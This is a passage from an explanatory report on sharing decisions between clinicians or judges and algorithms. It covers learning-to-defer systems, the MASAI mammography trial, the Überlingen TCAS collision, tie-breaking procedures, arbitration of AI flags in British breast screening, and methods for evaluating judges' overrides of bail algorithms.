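| Standard procedure | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| Program alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC, set to favour sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set to favour specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

CoDoC did at least as well as the standard procedure on both measures when set to favour specificity. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false positives, although the reduction calculated from the specificities in the table is about 20%. Radiologists would have made 0.7 readings per woman instead of 2.1, so the program alone would have decided for about two-thirds of the women.

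The result for the setting that favours sensitivity is less clear-cut. The researchers treated its specificity as no worse than the standard procedure's because they allowed a margin of 5 percentage points. Specificity actually fell by 1 point, which would mean about ten more false alarms per 1,000 women without cancer, and that might matter to a screening programme.

CoDoC can help only if clinicians do better than the program at some confidence scores. The researchers also tested CoDoC with five commercial programs that read chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis, using records from 23,954 people in Dhaka. For three of the programs, CoDoC raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points without a meaningful loss of sensitivity, but it required one human reading for every three or four patients.

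CoDoC did not improve on the two most accurate programs. To find out whether a better rule could have helped, the researchers allowed it up to ten separate ranges of scores and tuned it on the same cases they used to test it. Even with that advantage, it barely improved on the programs alone. A hospital could run the same check on its own records before paying for a deferral system. If the check shows little improvement, radiologists may still judge some cases better than the program, but the program's confidence score doesn't identify them.

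All these results come from replaying old records, in which radiologists had read ordinary mixtures of scans. In a clinic that used CoDoC, radiologists would see only the scans it sent them, with the easy ones mostly removed. As an earlier section described, radiologists' sensitivity and specificity were very different when they read a set of mammograms in which half the women had cancer. A rule that changes which cases experts see may therefore change the error rates it depends on.

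### When experts change

A rule learned from old records depends on the expert continuing to perform as before. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a mammography study of 197 radiologists in which specificity was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. In the skin clinic, a smaller decline would be enough to change who should take the case. If the doctor's accuracy on scarred skin fell from 95% to 88% late in a shift, the deduction for consultation would bring it down to 83%, and the program, at 85%, would be the better choice.

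Mou and colleagues built a system that considers the time and whether the expert's recent answers were right. On chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist who tires during the working week, it raised the AUROC from 0.792 to 0.836. AUROC is the chance of ranking a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it. The researchers exaggerated the radiologist's fatigue to make differences between methods easier to see, so the gain in a real hospital would probably be smaller.

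They also replayed the real answers of three people who had labelled everyday pictures, and accuracy rose by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, though the smallest gain could be due to chance. In simulations based on the same three people, most of the benefit came from knowing how accuracy usually changes over a session. Withholding all information about recent answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points. A hospital might therefore benefit substantially from taking only the time of day into account, without keeping a running score of each radiologist's mistakes, which managers could misuse to monitor staff.

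The available experts also change over time. CoDoC worked well with new experts in one test, improving the sensitivity, the specificity or both of every British radiologist whose readings it had not learned from. But those radiologists worked in the same screening programme as the ones it had learned from. Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, point out that standard methods assume a fixed group of experts, whereas clinicians work shifts and their accuracy may change. Their method keeps learning during use and chooses only among the experts available at the time.

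Under certain assumptions, the method's average shortfall per case against the best fixed rule of the same simple type provably shrinks towards zero. The guarantee improves slowly, since halving the limit on the shortfall takes about eight times as many cases. The method also has to make some choices at random to find out how good the alternatives are. That is harmless when sorting pictures, but a hospital would sometimes be giving a patient's case to the party that currently appears worse.

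When a new expert arrives, a system can start from data on other experts and adjust as evidence comes in. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, do this for numerical forecasts. They also show that an expert with poor raw accuracy may still be worth consulting. If a forecaster is always three degrees too high, the system can subtract three and get an accurate forecast. But the system may stop consulting the forecaster before it has learned this correction.

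### When reviewers are busy

In the ideal rule, a consultation always costs the same. In practice, each case sent to a busy expert delays all those behind it. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer*, worked out the best rule for a language model backed by experts with a queue. They assume that the experts are always right. If a wrong answer costs *e*, and sending one more case to the experts costs *M*, the system should defer when

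*chance that the model is right < 1 − M/e*

Here *M* includes the reviewer's time and the delay to later cases, so it grows with the queue. Suppose a wrong answer counts as a loss of 100. If the queue is empty and *M* is 5, the system should send the experts every answer with less than a 95% chance of being right. If a backlog raises *M* to 20, it should send only those below 80%.

In tests on medical exam questions, taking the queue into account made a large difference when the experts fell behind and none when they kept up. The rule minimizes total cost, but two patients with identical cases can be handled differently because of the queue. A hospital that finds this unacceptable would have to pay for enough reviewers to keep the threshold steady.

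### When only reviewed cases provide feedback

If the system accepts the model's answer, it may never get feedback on whether that answer was right. Saketos and colleagues show how this can make an early mistake permanent. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time at a certain level of confidence, and the system should defer to an expert whenever its accuracy is below 90%. The first ten answers reviewed at that level have an 11% chance of all being right. A system that bases its estimate only on these answers will put the model's accuracy at 100% and stop sending such cases to the experts, so it gets no more evidence that could correct the estimate.

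Their solution is to act on a cautious estimate, the lowest accuracy reasonably compatible with the results so far. By their formula, in a run of 50,000 cases, ten correct answers out of ten justify an estimate of only 27%, so the system keeps deferring to experts. The estimate rises above 90% only after about 125 correct answers in a row. This protects against false confidence in the model, but experts have to review many answers early on, including correct ones.

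The same problem affects what a system learns about the expert. Mou and colleagues note that a system that has stopped sending cases to a tired radiologist can't detect when the radiologist has recovered. They suggest occasionally deferring to the radiologist just to collect feedback. An occasional random review would also catch a model that has become less accurate, for instance after a hospital replaces its scanners.

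Cancer screening has another source of feedback, because some of the cancers it misses are found before the next appointment. Doctors call these interval cancers, and they were the main outcome in the largest trial so far of a system that allocates radiologists' work.

### The MASAI trial

In Sweden, as in Germany and Britain, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial tested a procedure in which an AI program first scored each scan's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read the scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to standard reading by two radiologists without AI.

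*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the main results after two years of follow-up. The workload figure comes from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
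| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Radiologists' reading workload | 44% lower | – |

This non-inferiority trial tested whether the new procedure was better than the old one or acceptably close to it. The researchers had decided in advance to tolerate an interval cancer rate up to 20% higher. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so even the upper end was just within the limit. The trial showed that radiologists could do far less reading without a large increase in interval cancers, but not that AI reduces these cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1.

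The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it doesn't measure how much patients benefited, because every extra cancer found at screening raises sensitivity. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Together with the sensitivities, these numbers imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other. AI-supported screening therefore found about 76 more cancers but prevented at most about 11 from surfacing between appointments. Some of the others would probably have been found at the next screening, and finding them earlier may or may not have helped. Some might never have caused harm.

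MASAI allocated cases more cautiously than CoDoC would. At least one radiologist read every scan, so the program never cleared a woman by itself. The score also reflected how likely a woman was to have cancer, not whether the program or a radiologist was more likely to be right about her. The trial is therefore evidence for concentrating radiologists' time on high-risk scans, but only indirect evidence for letting a program decide cases alone.

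The trial also cannot show how much the allocation itself contributed, because it compared two whole procedures. In the AI group, the risk score determined how many radiologists read each scan, and those radiologists also saw the program's marks. The marks might have produced all the extra detections, while single reading of low-risk scans saved the time and perhaps missed a few cancers. To separate the two effects, a trial would have to show the marks to radiologists in both groups but use the risk score to choose the number of readers in only one.

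## Settling a disagreement that has already occurred

Deferral avoids disagreements by having only one party decide each case. A hospital that wants both opinions can settle conflicts between them by applying a fixed rule or asking someone else.

### Fixed rules

If a hospital accepts the shared answer whenever the clinician and the algorithm agree on a yes-or-no question, it has only four fixed rules to choose from for handling disagreements. It can always follow the algorithm, always follow the clinician, act if either gives a positive result, or act only if both do.

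In the running example, the clinician's sensitivity and specificity are both 80%, the algorithm's are both 90%, and their errors are independent. A hospital that acts on a positive from either one misses a sick patient only if both the clinician and the algorithm do. The clinician misses 20% of sick patients and the algorithm misses a tenth of those, so the hospital misses 2% and its sensitivity is 98%. Its specificity is 72% (80% × 90%), because it clears a healthy patient only if both do. Requiring two positives instead gives a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 98%.

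The table shows the results for 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease. The last two columns show the harm when each false alarm counts as 1 unit and each miss counts as either 1 or 19.

| Rule | Misses | False alarms | Harm if a miss counts as 1 | Harm if a miss counts as 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on either positive | 2 | 252 | 254 | 290 |
| Follow the algorithm | 10 | 90 | 100 | 280 |
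| Follow the clinician | 20 | 180 | 200 | 560 |
| Require both positives | 28 | 18 | 46 | 550 |

A rule for settling disagreements determines what to do when only the expert or only the algorithm gives a positive, so the limits calculated earlier apply. It is best to require both positives if a miss is less than 4 times as harmful as a false alarm, to follow the algorithm if a miss is between 4 and about 20 times as harmful, and to act on either positive if the ratio is higher.

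Correlated errors make the two joint rules less extreme. With the moderate overlap assumed earlier (a covariance of 0.04), acting on either positive has a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 76%, while requiring both positives has a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 94%.

### When one source always prevails

A rule that one source always wins gives that source precedence. Aviation has such a rule for the last moments before a possible collision.

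Airliners carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS, which exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and calculates when they will be closest. At high altitude, it warns the crew about 48 seconds before that moment and orders a manoeuvre at about 35 seconds. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), the system projects the results of a climb and a descent, assuming that the pilot takes five seconds to respond, and picks whichever leaves more vertical distance between the aircraft. If both aircraft have TCAS, their computers coordinate so that they don't send both crews the same way.

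On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo plane were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich was working alone and busy with a late arrival on another screen. Maintenance work had disabled the visual alarm that would have warned him of the conflict more than two minutes ahead.

According to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, the controller noticed the conflict too late. Forty-three seconds before the collision, he told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds after he began speaking, TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

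According to *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an account by the US Federal Aviation Administration, the Tupolev's copilot then pointed out that TCAS said "climb". The commander answered that the controller was guiding them down, and they kept descending. The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS and descended too. The collision killed all 71 people on board the two aircraft.

Either the controller's instruction or the TCAS advisories would have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed the same source. The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction would have averted the collision if TCAS had not reacted, because the Boeing would have stayed level. The FAA concluded that the aircraft would not have collided if both crews had obeyed TCAS. The collision therefore happened because each crew followed a different source, not because one source was less accurate than the other.

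Both crews did what their airlines had taught them. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important tool for avoiding collisions, while the Boeing's operator trained pilots to follow TCAS. International guidance didn't settle the matter, because it left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority". A similar conflict had almost caused a collision in Japan 17 months earlier. A controller confused two flight numbers and told a Boeing 747 to descend just before TCAS instructed it to climb. The crew followed the controller and descended, but the other aircraft was also descending, following TCAS. The pilots saw each other in time, but the sudden manoeuvre seriously injured nine people on the 747.

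Stronger international rules took effect in November 2003. The UK CAA's rule *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* requires pilots to follow a TCAS order even if a controller says otherwise. They may refuse only if obeying would endanger the aircraft, and they must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a pilot reports such an order, the controller may not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

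The BFU gave several reasons for putting TCAS first. TCAS issues an order only when other safeguards, such as the controller, have failed or are not working well enough. Checking with the controller could take up the time needed to avoid a collision. The investigators accepted that pilots should in principle have the final say, but argued that in this situation a pilot "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give", which implies that broken-leg cases should be rare.

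The need for coordination is an even stronger reason to obey TCAS. An instruction for one crew to descend is safe only if the other crew doesn't descend too. A pilot who thought controllers were usually more accurate would still have good reason to obey TCAS, because the other crew will obey it and there is no time to agree on anything else.

Few medical disagreements are like this. A radiologist can usually take several minutes over a scan and doesn't have to coordinate with a second radiologist acting at the same moment. A hospital that gave its software precedence would lose whatever its doctors know that the software doesn't, without gaining any coordination.

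Even pilots often break the rule. Drozdowski and Michalski, in *What's Going On Up There?*, used radar data covering nine million flight hours to check how pilots responded to TCAS orders. They classified only 38% of the orders as followed. In 58% of cases, pilots either flew in the opposite direction or didn't follow the order. Compliance was much better 12 seconds after the order, but pilots still weren't following almost a third of the orders correctly.

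FlightGlobal reported that about half of pilots in the study didn't climb or descend fast enough when told to, and that opposite reactions, the most dangerous kind of failure, reached 22%. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization behind the study, said it could not directly determine whether the incorrect responses had made flying less safe.

Engineers have also made TCAS better at handling pilots who do not follow its instructions. In 2002 it could reverse an instruction, but only under conditions that the two descending aircraft did not meet. A version published in 2008 can do so in more situations, including some in which both aircraft are climbing or both are descending.

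### Asking a second person to break the tie

If there is time, a second person can settle the disagreement. Berger and colleagues studied one such procedure, which they call the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge the same case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person judges the case and that person's answer is final. The procedure resembles the second-opinion rule that Kempt and Nagel defend on moral grounds, and it ensures that a person has endorsed every final answer.

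The researchers compared this with the usual arrangement, in which a person receives the AI's advice and then decides. They used the ten datasets mentioned earlier, which contain more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people, including dermatologists, endoscopists and members of the public.

The tie-breaker did better in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points, with a 95% interval from 3.73 to 5.27. The tie-breaker required a second person in 22% of cases in the dataset with the fewest disagreements and 49% in the one with the most.

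The gain came from how the two procedures handled disagreements.

| When the AI disagreed with the first person | Person who received advice | Tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right: chose the AI's answer | 34% | 71% |
| AI was wrong: rejected the AI's answer | 80% | 47% |

People who received advice mostly kept their own first answer, whether or not it was right. Tie-breakers have no first answer to defend, but they still rejected fewer than half of the AI's wrong answers, because people tended to err on the same cases as the AI.

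As mentioned earlier, the AI was right in about 21 of every 34 disagreements. At the rates in the table, people with advice would settle 17 or 18 of the 34 correctly, and tie-breakers would settle 21. If the rates stayed the same, tie-breakers would do better than people with advice whenever the AI was right in more than about 47% of disagreements.

However, a hospital that followed the AI in every disagreement would also settle 21 of the 34 correctly. On average, then, the second person did no better than this rule, though the result varied between datasets. The 4.45-point gain is over people who received advice, which is a weaker standard than whichever of the person or the AI does better alone.

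The researchers simulated tie-breaking by pairing people who had judged the same case without advice, so nobody in these datasets served as a tie-breaker. A real tie-breaker would probably know about the disagreement and might know who had said what. Knowing this could help by prompting a more careful look, or it could bring back some of the bias that the procedure is meant to avoid.

### When the tie-breaker beats the AI alone

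Simple algebra shows when a tie-breaker is worth having. Let *p* be the accuracy of each person and *q* the accuracy of the AI, and suppose that all three judge independently. The final answer is right in three situations:

- The first person and the AI are both right, with probability *pq*.
- The first person is right, the AI is wrong and the second person is right, with probability *p*(1 − *q*)*p*.
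- The first person is wrong, the AI is right and the second person is right, with probability (1 − *p*)*qp*.

These add up to

*accuracy = p² + 2p(1 − p)q*

The procedure gives the same answer as a majority vote among two people and the AI, but the second person is asked only if the first person and the AI disagree. If both people would be right, which has probability *p*², the AI's answer makes no difference. If exactly one of them would be right, which has probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), the AI's vote decides the outcome.

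The procedure is more accurate than one person alone whenever the AI is right more than half the time. To beat the AI alone, the accuracy above has to exceed *q*, which happens when

*q < p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)*

If people are right 70% of the time, the limit is 0.49/0.58, or about 84.5%. If they are right 80% of the time, it is about 94%.

| AI's accuracy | With people who are 70% accurate | With people who are 80% accurate |
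|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78.4% | 86.4% |
| 80% | 82.6% | 89.6% |
| 90% | 86.8% | 92.8% |
| 95% | 88.9% | 94.4% |

An AI whose accuracy is above the limit is more likely to be right than two people who agree with each other and disagree with it. Some current models may already be above that limit. In the dermatology study described earlier, the model scored 88% and doctors scored 71%, which puts the limit at about 86%. The formula fits that study only roughly, because it assumes yes-or-no questions and independent errors.

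The most extreme of the ten datasets involved fake hotel reviews, where people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. On that task, people who received advice with explanations did better than the tie-breaker in three of seven versions of the experiment. Across all four datasets that included explanations, the tie-breaker did better in 11 of 16 comparisons.

One remedy is to choose a more accurate tie-breaker. Suppose a junior doctor is 70% accurate, the AI is 90% accurate, and a senior doctor who settles their disagreements is also 90% accurate. If their errors are independent, the final answer is right 93.6% of the time, compared with 86.8% if a second junior doctor settles the disagreements instead. The senior doctor alone is only as accurate as the AI and less accurate than this procedure, but has to review only the 34% of cases where the junior doctor and the AI disagree.

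Berger and colleagues found a similar pattern in five datasets where the same people had worked with and without advice. The least accurate third of participants did 17 points better with a tie-breaker from the most accurate third than with AI advice. With a tie-breaker from their own third, they did about 1 point worse than with AI advice. The best participants did 5.6 points better with a strong tie-breaker and 2.9 points worse with a weak one.

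Assuming independence is optimistic, since two doctors often make the same mistakes. If the second doctor always repeated the first doctor's answer, the procedure would be no more accurate than one doctor alone. A vote among doctors only would have the same problem. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), an earlier paper by the same group, shows that replacing some human votes with an AI's is at least as accurate as a majority vote among people if the AI is as accurate as they are, even when its errors are correlated with theirs. In the group's data, the procedure was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than the human vote and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements.

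A majority vote also ignores how common the disease is and how much harm each error does. If a second clinician with the same error rates broke ties in the running example, sensitivity and specificity would both be 92.8%, which means about 7 misses and 65 false alarms among 1,000 patients. If a miss is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, the total harm is about 202, less than under any of the four fixed rules. If the two errors are equally harmful, the total is 72, which is worse than the 46 from requiring both the first clinician and the algorithm to call a case positive, a rule that needs no second clinician.

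### Arbitration in British breast screening

In British breast screening, experts already settle disagreements between readers in a step called arbitration. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, studied what happens to this step when Google's mammography program replaces the second reader. Several of the researchers work for Google. The analysis covered 45,602 women screened at two London centres.

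The researchers compared two procedures on the same women. One used the original decisions of two human readers, and the other replaced the second reader's decision with the program's. One centre sent a case to arbitration only if its two readers disagreed, while the other did so whenever at least one reader wanted to recall the woman for tests. Together, the two procedures produced 8,732 cases for arbitration, which 22 readers working in pairs settled for the study. Unlike the simulated tie-breakers, they could see the first reader's opinion, the second reader's or program's opinion, and any earlier mammograms.

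The women's records covered 39 months after screening, so the researchers could check who had cancer. The pre-arbitration figures below count a woman as recalled if either reader wanted to recall her, so they show the results of the either-positive rule.

| | Two human readers: before | Two human readers: after | Reader and program: before | Reader and program: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
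| Interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next screening | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

The first row favours the human readers, because it counts only cancers that they originally found. The next two rows cover cancers that the original screening missed. Before arbitration, the reader and program together flagged about a third of these, more than twice as many as two human readers did. The arbitrators then rejected most of those flags, and the program's lead shrank to about 3 percentage points.

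Overall sensitivity was 49.2% with the program and 48.0% without it, and specificity was 96.8% with it and 96.5% without it. The new procedure easily met the study's criterion of being no more than 5 percentage points worse on either measure. But it did not detect significantly more cancers, and the researchers concluded that it did not find cancers earlier.

Arbitration still removed false alarms, as intended. By the study's percentages, it spared about 3,860 healthy women a recall in the AI arm, but it also sent home about 117 women with cancer whom the first reader or the program had flagged. That is about 33 avoided false alarms for each cancer lost. Recalling every woman flagged by either would therefore have been better only if missing a cancer was more than 33 times as bad as an unnecessary recall. The true break-even figure is probably higher, because tests after a recall would not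 have found all 117 cancers. Some tumours that turned up years later may have been too small to detect at the time.

### Why arbitrators overruled correct alerts

The arbitrators overruled 93 correct recalls by the program. Of these 93 cancers, 13 had been found at the original screening, 28 were interval cancers and 52 were found at the next screening. Warren and colleagues compared the program's marks with the locations of the cancers.

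| What the program had marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer and other places | 20 |
| One cancer but not another | 4 |
| Not the cancer | 36 |
| Cancer's location not recorded | 9 |

In 36 cases, the program was right that the woman should be recalled, but its marks gave the arbitrators no good reason to agree. They could correctly judge that a marked spot was harmless and still send home a woman who had cancer elsewhere in the image. Scoring only the program's recall decision hides this problem. The program flagged 27% of women with interval cancers, but it flagged the woman and marked the right place in only 16%. For cancers found at the next screening, the figure fell from 29% to 15%.

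Poor marks can't explain the 24 cases in which the program marked the cancer and nothing else. Earlier mammograms, which the program doesn't use, may have misled the arbitrators. About 75% of the 93 women had earlier images, compared with about 50% of all the women whose cases went to arbitration in the AI arm. A spot that looks the same as it did three years ago is less likely to be cancer, so a reader might reasonably dismiss an alert about it. This is information the program lacks, but unlike the hip cast in Meehl's example, it isn't conclusive.

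False marks may also have distracted the arbitrators. The 93 cases averaged 1.27 false marks each, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer. In a survey afterwards, 15 of 21 readers said they "somewhat trusted" the program, the second-lowest of five options. Over half said it was unreliable because it flagged too many calcifications (specks of calcium that are often harmless), and just as many mentioned cases with earlier images.

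The arbitrators' scepticism was mostly justified. The program recalled 3,124 women without cancer whose cases went to arbitration, and the arbitrators correctly overruled it for 2,307 of them. Overall, 96% of their overrides were right. If they had been less sceptical across the board, they would have accepted some of the 93 correct alerts they rejected, but also many more false ones.

The researchers suggest more selective changes. The program could examine earlier images, make fewer false marks, and show its confidence in each mark and the suspected type of abnormality. Readers could get feedback on how its alerts turned out. Screening centres could also recall a woman directly, without arbitration, when the program's confidence is very high, which would give the program precedence in those cases only.

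### The cost of more disagreements

Replacing a reader with a program saves reading time but creates more disagreements to settle. At the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, the share of women whose cases went to arbitration rose from 3.9% to 9.4%. At the centre that arbitrated every recall, it rose from 11.3% to 13.8%. The researchers estimated that total reading time fell by 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading.

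The companion study of the same program, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated the change for 115,973 women at five screening services.

| | Two human readers | Reader and program | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary readings by people | 249,916 | 133,943 | −46.4% |
| Arbitration readings | 7,740 | 12,408 | +60.3% |
| Total time, in ordinary readings | 288,616 | 195,983 | −32.1% |

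By these counts, the saving would disappear only if each arbitration took about 25 times as long as an ordinary reading. But at some services, specially trained radiographers read mammograms and only other staff arbitrate, so the added arbitration could overwork those staff even as total reading time falls.

The study also reported that cancer detection before arbitration rose by 17.7%. The reader and program together flagged 231 cancers that two human readers missed, and missed 40 that the two readers caught. Warren and colleagues' results suggest that arbitrators would reject many of the extra correct flags, so a hospital would probably see a smaller gain in diagnosed cancers.

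The number of disagreements also depends on the program's threshold for flagging a scan. When the researchers ran the program alongside ordinary screening in 2023, without letting it affect women's care, it initially recommended recalling 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The researchers had set the threshold using scans from 2016, which differed from the newer ones. Raising the threshold lowered the program's recall rates to 6.7% and 10%. If the program had been in real use, two weeks at the original threshold would have sent the arbitrators a very large number of cases.

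### Telling readers who made the first judgement

The London arbitrators knew which opinion came from the program, because its marks appeared on the images while the human readers' decisions were on paper. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, an experiment in Strasbourg, tested whether such knowledge matters. A program or one of five radiologists first marked suspicious areas on the mammograms of 220 women. Another radiologist then reviewed the marks and made the final decision. For a random half of the cases, this second reader was told whether the first reader was a person or the program.

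Second readers corrected 19.1% of first readers' errors when they knew who had made the first judgement, compared with 13.6% when they didn't. They also seemed to check the program's readings more closely than their colleagues'. After accounting for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that reading came from the program.

Despite that scrutiny, final decisions were right less often when the program read first (80.8%) than when a radiologist did (85.0%). The program raised more false alarms than the radiologists did. Second readers rejected 63% of its false marks on large, harmless calcifications but only 21% of those on harmless lumps. They also dismissed 13 correct marks on cancers.

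The experiment had only four second readers, and 85 of the 220 women had cancer, so radiologists might behave differently in ordinary screening. The result also differs from the Greek grading experiment, in which teachers deferred slightly more to a harsh score if they thought an AI had given it. The radiologists had been told about the program's accuracy and typical errors, so they may have known where to look for mistakes. If so, labeling advice as coming from an AI is useful mainly to people who know what the AI gets wrong.

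Hiding the source might therefore remove useful information as well as bias. As a compromise, arbitrators could record their own reading first, as the simulated tie-breakers did, and only then see the source of each opinion. Neither the London nor the Strasbourg study tested this.

### Options between acting and dismissing

Arbitration usually ends in a yes or no, but a rejected alert can still be informative. In the London study, the arbitrators overruled the program's recall for about 2,400 women, and 93 of them (3.9%) were found to have cancer by the end of the follow-up. The study's figures imply a rate of about 0.7% among the other women who were not recalled. The arbitrators were right about most of the 2,400, but these women were still about six times as likely to have cancer as the others who were not recalled.

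Warren and colleagues mention earlier follow-up or additional imaging as other ways to use the program. British women normally wait three years for their next screening. Inviting all 2,400 back after one year would mean about 26 extra appointments for each woman with cancer, and some of those cancers would still be too small to find. A trial would have to show whether the rest would be caught early enough to matter.

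## Checking from records whether overrides improve decisions

On a yes-or-no question, overrides raise accuracy only if more than half of them are right, so an institution needs to find out how many were. The London arbitration study could count them because its researchers eventually learned which women had cancer, whether or not they had been recalled. Courts and employers can't do this, because a defendant in jail can't miss a court date and a company never learns how a rejected applicant would have done the job. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone can see.

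### Outcomes seen for only one choice

Suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants before trial. An algorithm would also release 800, but not exactly the same people. "Misconduct" here means missing a court date or getting arrested for a new crime before the case ends.

| | Defendants | Misconduct on record | If the judge's reasons were good | If they were worthless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both would release | 700 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
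| Only the judge would release | 100 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Only the algorithm would release | 100 | Unknown | 50 | 10 |
| Both would jail | 100 | Unknown | – | – |
| Rate among the judge's 800 | | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Rate among the algorithm's 800 | | 10% (of 700) | 15% | 10% |

The court's records show outcomes for only 700 of the 800 people the algorithm would release, because the judge jailed the other 100. The 700 have a misconduct rate of 10%, so the algorithm seems to do better than the judge. But if the judge had good reasons to jail the other 100, such as a threat to a witness, half of them might have committed misconduct after release. The algorithm would then have done worse than the judge, and an analyst couldn't rule this out from the records because they would be the same in either case.

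A cautious analyst could calculate both extremes, assuming first that nobody in jail would have committed misconduct if released, and then that everybody would have. In the example, this puts the algorithm's rate between about 9% and 21%. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) applied this method to real bail decisions and could conclude only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than an algorithm.

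### Comparing strict and lenient judges

Many courts give each case to whichever judge is on duty, which assigns cases nearly at random. Strict and lenient judges therefore see similar defendants, so a lenient judge's records show what happens after the release of people whom a strict judge would have jailed.

In the example, the judge released 87.5% of the people the algorithm would release, and 10% of those committed misconduct. Suppose that among similar defendants, a second judge releases 90% of the people the algorithm would release, with a misconduct rate of 11%, and a third releases 95%, with a rate of 13%. If the trend is linear, releasing everyone the algorithm would release gives a rate of 15%. That is the algorithm's true rate, so the first judge did better, with an overall rate of 12.5%.

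This method depends on four assumptions. Cases must be assigned to judges effectively at random, at least among cases that arrive on the same shift. The trend must continue up to a 100% release rate, which is safer to assume if some judges already release nearly everyone. The assigned judge must affect misconduct only by releasing or jailing the defendant. The recorded outcome must be what judges are trying to prevent.

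*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) uses the near-random assignment of cases to judges to compare bail decisions with a machine-learning model. In one simulation, following the model could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. The paper reports that every category of crime, including violent crime, could fall while racial disparities shrank.

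Those results are about what a model could do in place of judges. Angelova and colleagues studied judges who saw an algorithm's recommendation and could override it. Their data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large city in the eastern United States from 2016 to 2020. The judges released 54% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining, and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

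For each judge, the researchers estimated how much misconduct would have occurred if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants, so that judges wouldn't count as less skilled merely for being more lenient. On average, the misconduct rate under the judges' decisions was 2.4 percentage points higher than under the algorithm's. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than random release would have, though the 69% figure has a wide margin of error.

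The judges may even have jailed defendants who were less risky, on average, than those they released. The misconduct rate was 15.9% among the released defendants, but the researchers estimate that it would have been 14.7% if everyone had been released. The gap is only slightly larger than the standard error of the estimate, so it could be due to chance.

### What the better judges did differently

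The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. This was probably not just luck, because judges' results in the first half of their cases correlated at 0.64 with their results in the second half, after correction for statistical noise. *Man and machine* still treats the explanation for their success as only suggestive, because the study had 62 judges.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker ones and used its inputs in much the same way. They differed in how they used facts the algorithm did not consider. The weaker judges were less likely than the better ones to release someone who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more likely to release people when court staff had noted a warning, such as a threat to others, although these warnings did predict misconduct. In a survey, the weaker judges gave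 more importance to demographic factors such as race, and the better judges gave more to mental health, drug use and financial resources.

Unrelated earlier cases also affected the weaker judges' decisions. After these judges heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over four shifts, even though the later defendants had nothing to do with that case. The better judges' release rate hardly changed.

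A court would struggle to pick the better judges from their biographies. Experience, sex, race and political affiliation made no clear difference. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but the researchers tested several characteristics, and one such result could arise by chance. The court could not rank its judges by their records either, because most estimates for individual judges are too imprecise.

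Some of the better judges' advantage may come from the conditions they set for release rather than from prediction. They more often required treatment for drug or alcohol problems, or supervision before trial. If these conditions prevent misconduct, the assumption that judges affect misconduct only by releasing or jailing people is false.

### Hiring managers who made exceptions

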